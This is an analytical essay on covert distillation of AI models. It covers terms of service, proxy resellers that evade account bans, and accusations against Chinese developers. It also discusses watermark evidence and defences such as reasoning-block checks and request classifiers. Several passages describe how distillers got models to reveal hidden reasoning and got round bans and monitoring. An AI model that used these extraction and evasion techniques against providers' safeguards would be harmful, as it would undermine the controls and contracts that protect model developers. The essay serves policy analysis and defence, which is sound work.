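# Large-scale model distillation: should law replace enforcement by individual AI companies?

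## What distillation is and how companies police it now

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of the ability of large ones. It also lets one company learn from a model that another company built. Since February 2026, US companies and government agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this covertly and on a large scale. The companies call such an operation a "distillation attack". A more neutral name is "extraction campaign", which means the covert, coordinated, large-scale collection of a model's outputs for distillation, without permission from the provider (the company that develops the model and sells access to it).

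For now, AI companies police distillation themselves, mostly through contracts and account closures. Whether law should take over depends partly on what the technique involves, because a rule that covered every kind of distillation would also cover much ordinary AI development.

### From matching probabilities to training on answers

The name "distillation" goes back to a 2015 paper by Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. They designed their method for image and speech recognition, well before today's language models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

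An image classifier given a photograph of a husky assigns a probability to every label it knows, say 80 per cent husky, 19 per cent wolf and 1 per cent cat. Hinton and his colleagues trained the student to reproduce all of these probabilities. If p(i) is the teacher's probability for label i and q(i) is the student's, training minimises −Σ p(i) log q(i), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. They also flattened the probabilities first, so that the small ones carried more weight. The student learns that huskies look a lot like wolves and hardly at all like cats, which it couldn't learn from the label "husky" alone.

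A language model does something similar one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The developer runs the model on its own machines and can read all of these probabilities, but customers generally can't, because they reach the model through an API, an interface that takes in a request and returns the finished text. With only that text, the formula above gives the returned token all of the teacher's probability, and the sum reduces to −log q for that token, which is the same as ordinary training on text. A customer could in principle estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and tallying the replies, but this would take an impractical number of requests for all but very short answers.

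People now use "distillation" for something looser than the 2015 method. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data", meaning training material that a model wrote, would be a better description. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, records the replies, and trains the student to reproduce them.

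A richer form of distillation trains the student on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, so the student learns the steps of a solution as well as the result. Providers often hide or summarise traces for this reason, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation probably explains why Google stopped showing Gemini's. Hiding traces is only a partial barrier, because a customer can show the model a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports this technique. The reconstruction may differ from the hidden original, but a student can still train on it.

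The teacher can also act as a judge in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts at a task and is rewarded for the good ones. The teacher's answers cannot replace the student's attempts, but the teacher can score those attempts against a rubric, and the scores become the reward. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) includes this use in the modern meaning of distillation. The student may never be trained on any of the teacher's text, so a rule about "training on a model's text" would not cover this method.

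### How common it is

Providers routinely distil their own models. Toner cites Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Lambert cites a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus.

People who build open models also depend on synthetic data, often from models they do not own. Lambert's team generated it for Olmo 3 using millions of hours of supercomputer time and donated cloud credits, because they had neither the chips nor the money to do otherwise. He describes most distillation as fairly benign, since developers pay to use a model to clean up and refine data they already have. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and Toner says the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor.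 The White House has accused Chinese firms of extraction campaigns, but Sokhansanj quotes its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

Distillation between direct rivals is harder to document because companies rarely disclose it. The plainest public statement came from Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. He had sued OpenAI, which he helped found, over what he called a betrayal of its non-profit mission. At the trial of *Musk v. Altman* on 30 April 2026, an OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," and conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. TechRound, drawing on reports by the New York Times and Reuters, reports that he later said using other AIs "to validate your AI" is standard practice.

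Musk's admission about xAI is credible because it was awkward for him to make. His claim about the industry is weaker evidence, because a witness explaining his own company's conduct has a strong reason to call it normal, and because validating a model against a rival's is different from training on the rival's outputs. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) probably gives the fairest summary, which is that the practice is common and becoming less accepted in the industry.

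### How a provider enforces its own ban

Enforcement starts with the terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers from using their services to build rival models, but the wording differs.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". API customers accept a separate Services Agreement, which bars them from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", apart from a "Permitted Exception". An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, explicitly allowed customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models and to train models that classify or organise data, if they kept the latter to themselves. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, customers "may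 not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services".

Anthropic has two overlapping clauses. Its Commercial Terms, which govern the API, forbid access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval, according to the copy held by ConductAtlas, a contract archive. Those terms date from June 2025 and were unchanged when ConductAtlas last captured them in October 2026. The wider clause is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It forbids anyone to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, even if the new model does not compete with Claude. On its face, a university group would need Anthropic's permission to train a spam filter on Claude's answers. The competing-model clause in OpenAI's API contract would not restrict the same group.

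The companies have acted against much less distillation than they forbid. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that US academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, and that the worry faded during 2024. As of February 2026, he knew of no action against any of the smaller builders. This may be good news for researchers, but they still depend on the companies choosing not to enforce the clauses.

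OpenAI's contracts also assign API customers whatever rights it has in the text they receive, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do the same for individual users who comply with the terms. By accepting the ban on distillation, customers therefore promise to limit how they use text that, as between them and the company, they already own. The courts must decide whether breaking that promise is unlawful in any way beyond breach of contract.

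Providers also restrict who may buy access. Google limits the Gemini API to listed regions. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, nor to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that firms from restricted countries were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

Companies also monitor requests for signs of distillation, though a single request rarely reveals it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning in full. Many honest customers might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest distillation. Anthropic therefore runs software that looks for such patterns across accounts. It has also tightened identity checks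 on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so enforcement already involves some cooperation.

Anthropic reserves the right to act on suspicion of a breach alone, by warning the user, slowing or limiting access, or suspending or ending it. OpenAI must give a business customer written notice and thirty days to fix a material breach before ending the contract over it. But it can suspend access in the meantime, without notice where it judges that reasonably necessary. Individual users can appeal to OpenAI's own support team.

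A company's last resort is a legal claim. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with users to private arbitration, but OpenAI can still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

Until that last step, the company that wrote the rule also detects suspected breaches, decides whether they happened and imposes the penalty. This is quick and cheap, and losing access is a serious threat to an ordinary customer who uses a real name and whose business depends on the account. But Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity, and a customer whose heavy but honest use resembles extraction can complain only to the provider.

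### How proxy resellers get around it

A provider can exclude a firm only if it can identify that firm. Proxy resellers sell access to a model through accounts that hide the real user. A reseller opens or takes over many accounts in other names, forwards each customer request through one of them, and passes the answer back. The provider sees the account and its payment method, but not the firm that sent the request.

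Cloud companies and authorised resellers sell access to the same models with the providers' permission, so reselling is not suspicious in itself. The concealment, however, violates the providers' terms. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised reselling and proxying, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and opening a new account to get around a ban. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or to trade API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software.

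Such clauses do little against a business that expects to lose accounts. Anthropic describes networks that spread their traffic across its own API and several cloud platforms, so that no single closure disables them, and that replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which obscured the pattern that monitoring depends on. These details come from a company that wants government help, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind them. The basic method is still plausible, because it requires only many accounts and a server to forward requests.

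Chasing accounts costs the provider money, and closing one penalizes the reseller, whose prices already account for such losses. The developer buying access through the reseller switches to another account and may never have accepted the provider's terms.

### Three choices for the state

Lawmakers can leave enforcement to the companies, which would go on writing terms, monitoring traffic and closing accounts at their own expense. A provider that could not tolerate extraction could also withdraw its best model from the API and offer it only inside its own products. Lambert raises this option in Interconnects but doubts that any leading company will risk it soon, because API access is so basic to the business.

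Alternatively, the state can support the companies' enforcement without replacing it, which is the approach Sokhansanj favours. He proposes limited protection from antitrust law so that rival providers can share information about suspicious accounts, and government help in identifying proxy networks and building legal cases. The providers would still decide whom to serve and on what terms.

The most ambitious course is to replace private enforcement with public rules. A legislature or an agency would define the forbidden conduct, and public authorities would investigate and punish it regardless of any contract. These rules could apply even to developers who never accepted a provider's terms. Companies that gain from a broad definition of improper distillation would no longer set it, unless they ended up writing the statute. Sokhansanj fears a similar outcome, in which a law against distillation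 in effect gives AI companies a new property right in their models' outputs and so protects them from legitimate competitors. Public enforcers would still need the providers' cooperation, because the records of who sent which requests are largely on the providers' servers.

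## Establishing who extracted what, and how much it helped

The public accusations also depend on providers' records. Most of what outsiders know about extraction campaigns comes from the targeted companies, and most of the rest comes from US agencies that have not explained how they know it.

Each accusation contains four claims: that somebody sent the requests, that a particular firm was behind them, that the firm trained a model on the answers, and that the training improved the model. A provider sees the requests directly and can often identify the firm, a step known as attribution. It rarely sees what happens to the answers, and it cannot directly observe how much they helped. The published evidence also gets weaker from the first claim to the last.

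### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Lambert writes in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using tricks to get hidden reasoning traces out of the API. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" for the charge but did not present it.

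OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House select committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on the memo. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the requests' origin. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers. As Bloomberg described it, the memo covered methods but did not give the number of accounts or requests or explain how OpenAI had linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

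DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier told the referees of their R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web text used to train its base model could include AI output that other people had posted.

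Both accounts could be true. Much of the memo concerns how DeepSeek's staff got access in the year after R1 came out, when the company was working on R1's successors. The masked routers are good evidence that somebody knew OpenAI would object, but weak evidence about what went into R1, which DeepSeek had already released.

### The first counts, from Google and Anthropic

Google's disclosure, also from February 2026, is the least detailed. Lawfare summarizes it as an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. A busy commercial application can send that many in a day, so little can be inferred from the number alone. Lawfare names no culprit, but Toner told the Senate that Chinese firms had carried out the campaigns that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

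Anthropic gave far more detail that month. It attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified each firm with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata (information sent with a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some cases, but does not specify which.

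The evidence differs by firm. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace the activity to specific researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day, so the matches to named people seem to be stronger evidence than the switch.

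Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released a summary without addresses, account names or log extracts. Publishing the raw material would show distillers how Anthropic catches them and might expose uninvolved customers, which are decent reasons to withhold it. But Anthropic competes with these firms, and it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips, which it supports. Someone without those interests would have to examine the logs before a government could fairly punish anyone based on them.

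The accused companies had not responded by 20 July 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, responded for the Chinese government, telling a conference in Shanghai that some countries were making a fuss about distillation and that this was mistaken and counterproductive.

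### What Anthropic reported in September

By then Anthropic had made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

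Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of any campaign. It covers seven Chinese developers and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then used the results to train its Qwen models. A fixed instruction like this helps with attribution because it links requests from thousands of otherwise unrelated accounts.

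Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers believed they were using Kimi but were reading Claude's replies. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Both firms also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, and the firms got Claude to turn that reference back into text in a new session.

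The relayed requests are some of the best evidence of who was responsible, because they came from the accused firms' own customers. Anthropic describes one user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who thought he was using Kimi when he asked for an analysis of surveillance footage. A dishonest reseller seems a less likely explanation, because such a reseller would normally pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, whereas these customers asked for the cheaper model and got the more expensive one.

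Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days. It used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected, but also to grade outputs and filter training data. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude in more than 400,000 requests. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A firm that buys transcripts can train on Claude's outputs without opening an account, so identifying who sent the requests would not reveal who trained on the answers.

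Some of Anthropic's inferences are weaker. It says MiniMax set up a proxy reseller through a shell company to harvest exchanges, citing as evidence that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones. But people in China use proxy resellers to get models they cannot buy openly, and they can buy Chinese models directly. A reseller with no interest in training data might well offer the same models.

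Attribution is also more complicated than it appears from the totals, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to assign each exchange to a company, and it has not published its rule for doing so. In the same report, it lists web domains and a network address that other investigators can check for a fraudulent dating-app network, but it gives nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns.

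### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and had trained models on advanced Nvidia servers that were either newly acquired or located in Thailand. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment.

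Outside researchers immediately objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). China's government said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Days later, it accused US firms in turn of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

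Anthropic's September report supports part of what Kratsios said. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, just before and around K3's release, and says the company reached Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts. But it says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only case study that discusses Fable is Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards.

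So Anthropic's published evidence makes it likely that Moonshot was extracting from Claude while it finished K3. The evidence that Fable was the teacher is much weaker, though the government may have had other sources. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. This second complaint adds some weight to the general charge, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

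### Checking the agencies' advisory

The broadest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from US models over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

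The advisory's "Attribution" section contains only conclusions. The agencies do not say whether they relied on the companies' logs, intercepted communications or informants. They do list the models each firm allegedly used as teachers, and anyone can compare those lists with public release dates.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, then published revised versions under the same names. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train V3 and R1. The table shows the ten whose names match a released product.

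| Teacher model in the advisory | Released | First V3 or R1 version to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Revised V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Revised R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Revised R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
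| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, late August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version the same day, full version December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI product. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

Eight of the twelve teachers did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1, the model that made the company famous, so they cannot have contributed to that model or to the original V3. The revised R1 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and FDD notes that some developers suspected at the time that it had used Gemini. The full V3.2 could have drawn on all twelve. The agencies' dates are still wrong, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after mid-2025.

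The error matters for one of the advisory's main arguments. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. The figure is indeed narrow, and DeepSeek said in its technical report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. But the figure is for the original V3, and most of the listed teachers have no bearing on it because only the older GPT-4 models were available in time to contribute.

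MiniMax's entry has the same problem. The agencies say the firm distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model. M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the Gemini 3 Pro claim can only be true of a later version.

The entry for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so Moonshot could distil it on its own machines without an account and without bypassing any access control. The agencies say they regard distillation as a legitimate technique and object to the covert, malicious kind, but the list does not separate the two. A statute drafted from that list would prohibit conduct that OpenAI's licence allows.

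These mistakes look more like careless compiling than signs that the underlying claim is false. The agencies may well have good evidence that staff at these firms used these models. But readers can't tell from the advisory which models went into which product, and a public authority would have to prove that link.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies. That is correct, but it does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the better-documented part of the complaint.

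### How much text the campaigns collected

Lambert made the first serious public attempt to estimate how much training data the exchanges contained. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic's February count attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would total 164 to 410 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times the roughly 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for his team's Olmo 3. Lambert called this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

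DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert thought that a small team was probably experimenting and that the effect on DeepSeek's next model would be negligible.

He wrote that in February. The same assumption gives very different results for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September.

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Tokens, by Lambert's assumption |
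|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 4 to 10 billion |

In two weeks in July, the company generated about eighty times as many exchanges as the whole campaign that Lambert dismissed, so his reason for calling DeepSeek's distillation negligible no longer holds.

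All of these figures are probably too high as estimates of useful training text. In long coding tasks, the software typically resends the whole conversation at each step, so the same tokens can appear many times. Some exchanges served customers or helped engineers with their own work. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it already had. Developers also discard much of what they collect, and Lambert says they usually get a few good tokens by using many. However, providers count only what they detect, and most published counts cover only Claude.

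### How much it helped

Anthropic trained student models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model solves by writing code. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4 per cent and the one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent, a difference of 43 problems.

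This large difference on a demanding test explains why the firms went to such trouble to recover hidden reasoning. But the comparison is between two kinds of distillation. To measure what distillation itself contributed, we would need the same student's score before either kind of training, because a student that was already good at coding would have gained much less than one that started from nothing. Anthropic also says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, including in subjects the exchanges hardly touched, but it gave no figures for this in its September report.

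The agencies call distillation the critical core because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak argument. A firm may collect many model outputs just because they are cheap, and with stolen payment cards they may cost almost nothing. Scale is good evidence that the firms expected a benefit, but it shows very little about how their models would have turned out without distillation.

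Lambert bases his doubts on how developers build models. Adding a teacher's outputs to an existing training process is difficult, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher makes a student worse. Reinforcement learning now takes up much of the effort in training the best models, and most of the computing power it uses goes to the student's own attempts, which no other model can supply. Chinese developers' published research shows that they are good at reinforcement learning. Lambert grants that distillation can bring massive gains in a specific skill that a developer has not yet learned to train, and that it is a way around a shortage of chips, but he would still not call it a crucial factor.

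Toner came to a similar view in April. She found strong evidence that distillation occurs, but called it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese firms keep up. She said distillation can let a developer shorten or skip parts of training, but cannot reproduce a whole model.

Lambert and Toner both wrote before the September figures, and they might now put the effect higher. The use of Claude as a grader also slightly weakens the argument from reinforcement learning. The evidence suggests that distillation gives these firms a real advantage in coding and multi-step tasks, and probably saves them months there. The evidence does not support the agencies' stronger claim. Nobody outside the firms has compared one of their models with a version trained without US outputs, which would settle the question.

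These firms' next few models may provide a rougher test. Kratsios wrote in an April memo, quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that models built on such "fragile foundations" might not hold up as detection improved. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the data harvested from Claude had fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is the core of the firms' strategy, their new models should drop noticeably further behind. If the gap stays the same, either the advantage was modest or the firms have switched to another provider's models, and it will be hard to tell which.

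### Whether a watermark could prove it

All the evidence so far comes from the teacher's side. Proof found in the student would be much more convincing, and watermarks might let an investigator find it.

A model usually has several acceptable next tokens. To watermark its text, a provider can use a secret key to steer the apparently random choice among them. The text reads normally but contains a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can find. A student model that trains on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the pattern, and researchers call such a student "radioactive".

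The older test for this counts how often the suspect model picks tokens that the watermark favours. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proposes a more sensitive method. The investigator asks the suspect model a set of questions and records how training on each answer would change the parameters of a small, fixed model. The investigator does the same with the teacher's answers under the real key and under many decoy keys that the provider never used. After subtracting the changes that unwatermarked models also produce, the investigator checks which key produces changes most like those from the suspect's answers.

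If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1). With 999 decoys and the real key scoring above all of them, the p-value is 1/1,000, which is the chance that the real key would come first if the suspect's answers were unrelated to it.

Chang and colleagues tested this method on 1,200 student models they had distilled from one teacher on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the method caught 79 per cent of them when the watermark based each choice on one preceding token, and 45 per cent when it used three. The older method caught 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent in the same two settings. Detection still worked after compression of the student and further reinforcement learning.

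The low rate of false positives is impressive, and for a legal case it matters more than the missed students. But the largest student in the tests had 8.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion Moonshot gives for Kimi K3. Further training on clean text can also hide the pattern from anyone who sees only the model's answers, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation.

The method also does not work retroactively. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and the campaigns against Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all came too early for this to help. A watermark also would not reveal that a firm had used Claude only to grade its model's attempts, because the model never trains on the text Claude writes as a grader.

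A positive result would show that the student had learned from the teacher's text, but not how the developer got that text. Some might come from fraudulent accounts, some from transcripts bought from a data vendor, and some from web pages where ordinary users had posted Claude's answers. DeepSeek gives roughly this last explanation for any OpenAI output in R1's base model. To prove an extraction campaign, an authority would still need the provider's logs and would have to match them to the student.

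Investigators would also have to avoid mistaking relaying for distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes answered their customers with Claude's own text, so a watermark test run through either firm's API could find Claude's pattern in a reply that Claude had written. With an open-weight model, investigators can avoid this by downloading the parameters and running the model privately. Chang and colleagues find that access to the parameters also makes the pattern easier to detect, even after the clean training that hides it from outside tests. A firm that publishes its weights, as Chinese developers have done with many of their strongest models, is therefore easier to catch than one that keeps them secret.

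## What a model provider can do by technical means

A provider can refuse to serve a firm on suspicion, without proving what the firm trained. It can act while a campaign is still running, using software it already controls. Anthropic's results from October suggest that such measures can greatly reduce extraction. But most of them also affect honest customers, and none protects other companies' models.

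### Checking customers and spotting coordination

Identity checks can stop a distillation campaign before it collects any model outputs. They make the most sense at sign-up because, according to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, distillation-related abuse is most concentrated in new accounts.

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, points to the market in stolen API keys that Anthropic described in September. Most often, legitimate customers had exposed the keys by accident, for example in public code or inside an app. The thief's requests then appear under the name of a verified business, and Anthropic's Commercial Terms make that business responsible for everything done through its account.

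The provider also has to watch how accounts behave. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually high usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. The agencies say Chinese firms buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, a practice these checks might reveal.

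None of these signs is conclusive, since a start-up may reach its usage limit on the day it launches a product. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caliber* that heavy honest use and distributed extraction can overlap in volume and content. Providers therefore set their detectors cautiously and let some extraction through. Volume is an especially poor guide when the distiller wants only one skill. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on defences against multi-account campaigns, notes that copying a single valuable capability typically takes far less data than imitating a model's general behaviour.

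### Restricting access to reasoning

Anthropic has focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, which it believes distillers want most. The API returns this reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude has the full context. Distillers had been getting Claude to print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer chooses, removes the affected blocks and reports which ones it removed. On several recent models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. 许 reports that Anthropic also prevents older models from reading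 the reasoning of newer ones.

This causes some trouble for honest developers. Software for long tasks often condenses the earlier part of a conversation to save space, or adds tools midway, and either change can now produce an error. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases, but developers have to update their software to use them. Until they do, they can keep a program running by dropping the blocks, but it will use significantly more output tokens.

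Anthropic phased in the restriction. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every API account. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a distiller cannot avoid it by switching cloud platforms.

### Blocking requests, and how often a block is wrong

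Anthropic also screens individual requests for attempts to extract reasoning. The filter has two stages, a design that Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains for a different safeguard. A classifier that needs little compute checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first classifier can be set to flag too many requests, because a flag only triggers the second check. If, for example, it flags 5 per cent of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly confirms 2 per cent of those, the filter blocks 0.1 per cent of honest requests. The second classifier needs more compute, but it runs on only a small part of the traffic.

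According to 许, Anthropic puts the actual false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, close to the standard of its safeguards against help with biological weapons. That is a very good rate, but it is the share of honest requests that the filter blocks. Someone judging a blocked customer needs to know what share of blocked requests are honest, which depends on how common extraction is.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is an extraction request, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 950 of the 1,000 extraction requests and 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Legitimate requests would therefore make up 999 of the 1,949 blocked, or about 51 per cent.

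In general, if p is the share of requests that are extraction, c the share of extraction that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, the legitimate share of blocked requests is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]. With c and f as above, it changes sharply with p:

| Extraction as a share of requests | Extraction requests blocked, per million | Honest requests blocked, per million | Honest share of all blocks |
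|---|---|---|---|
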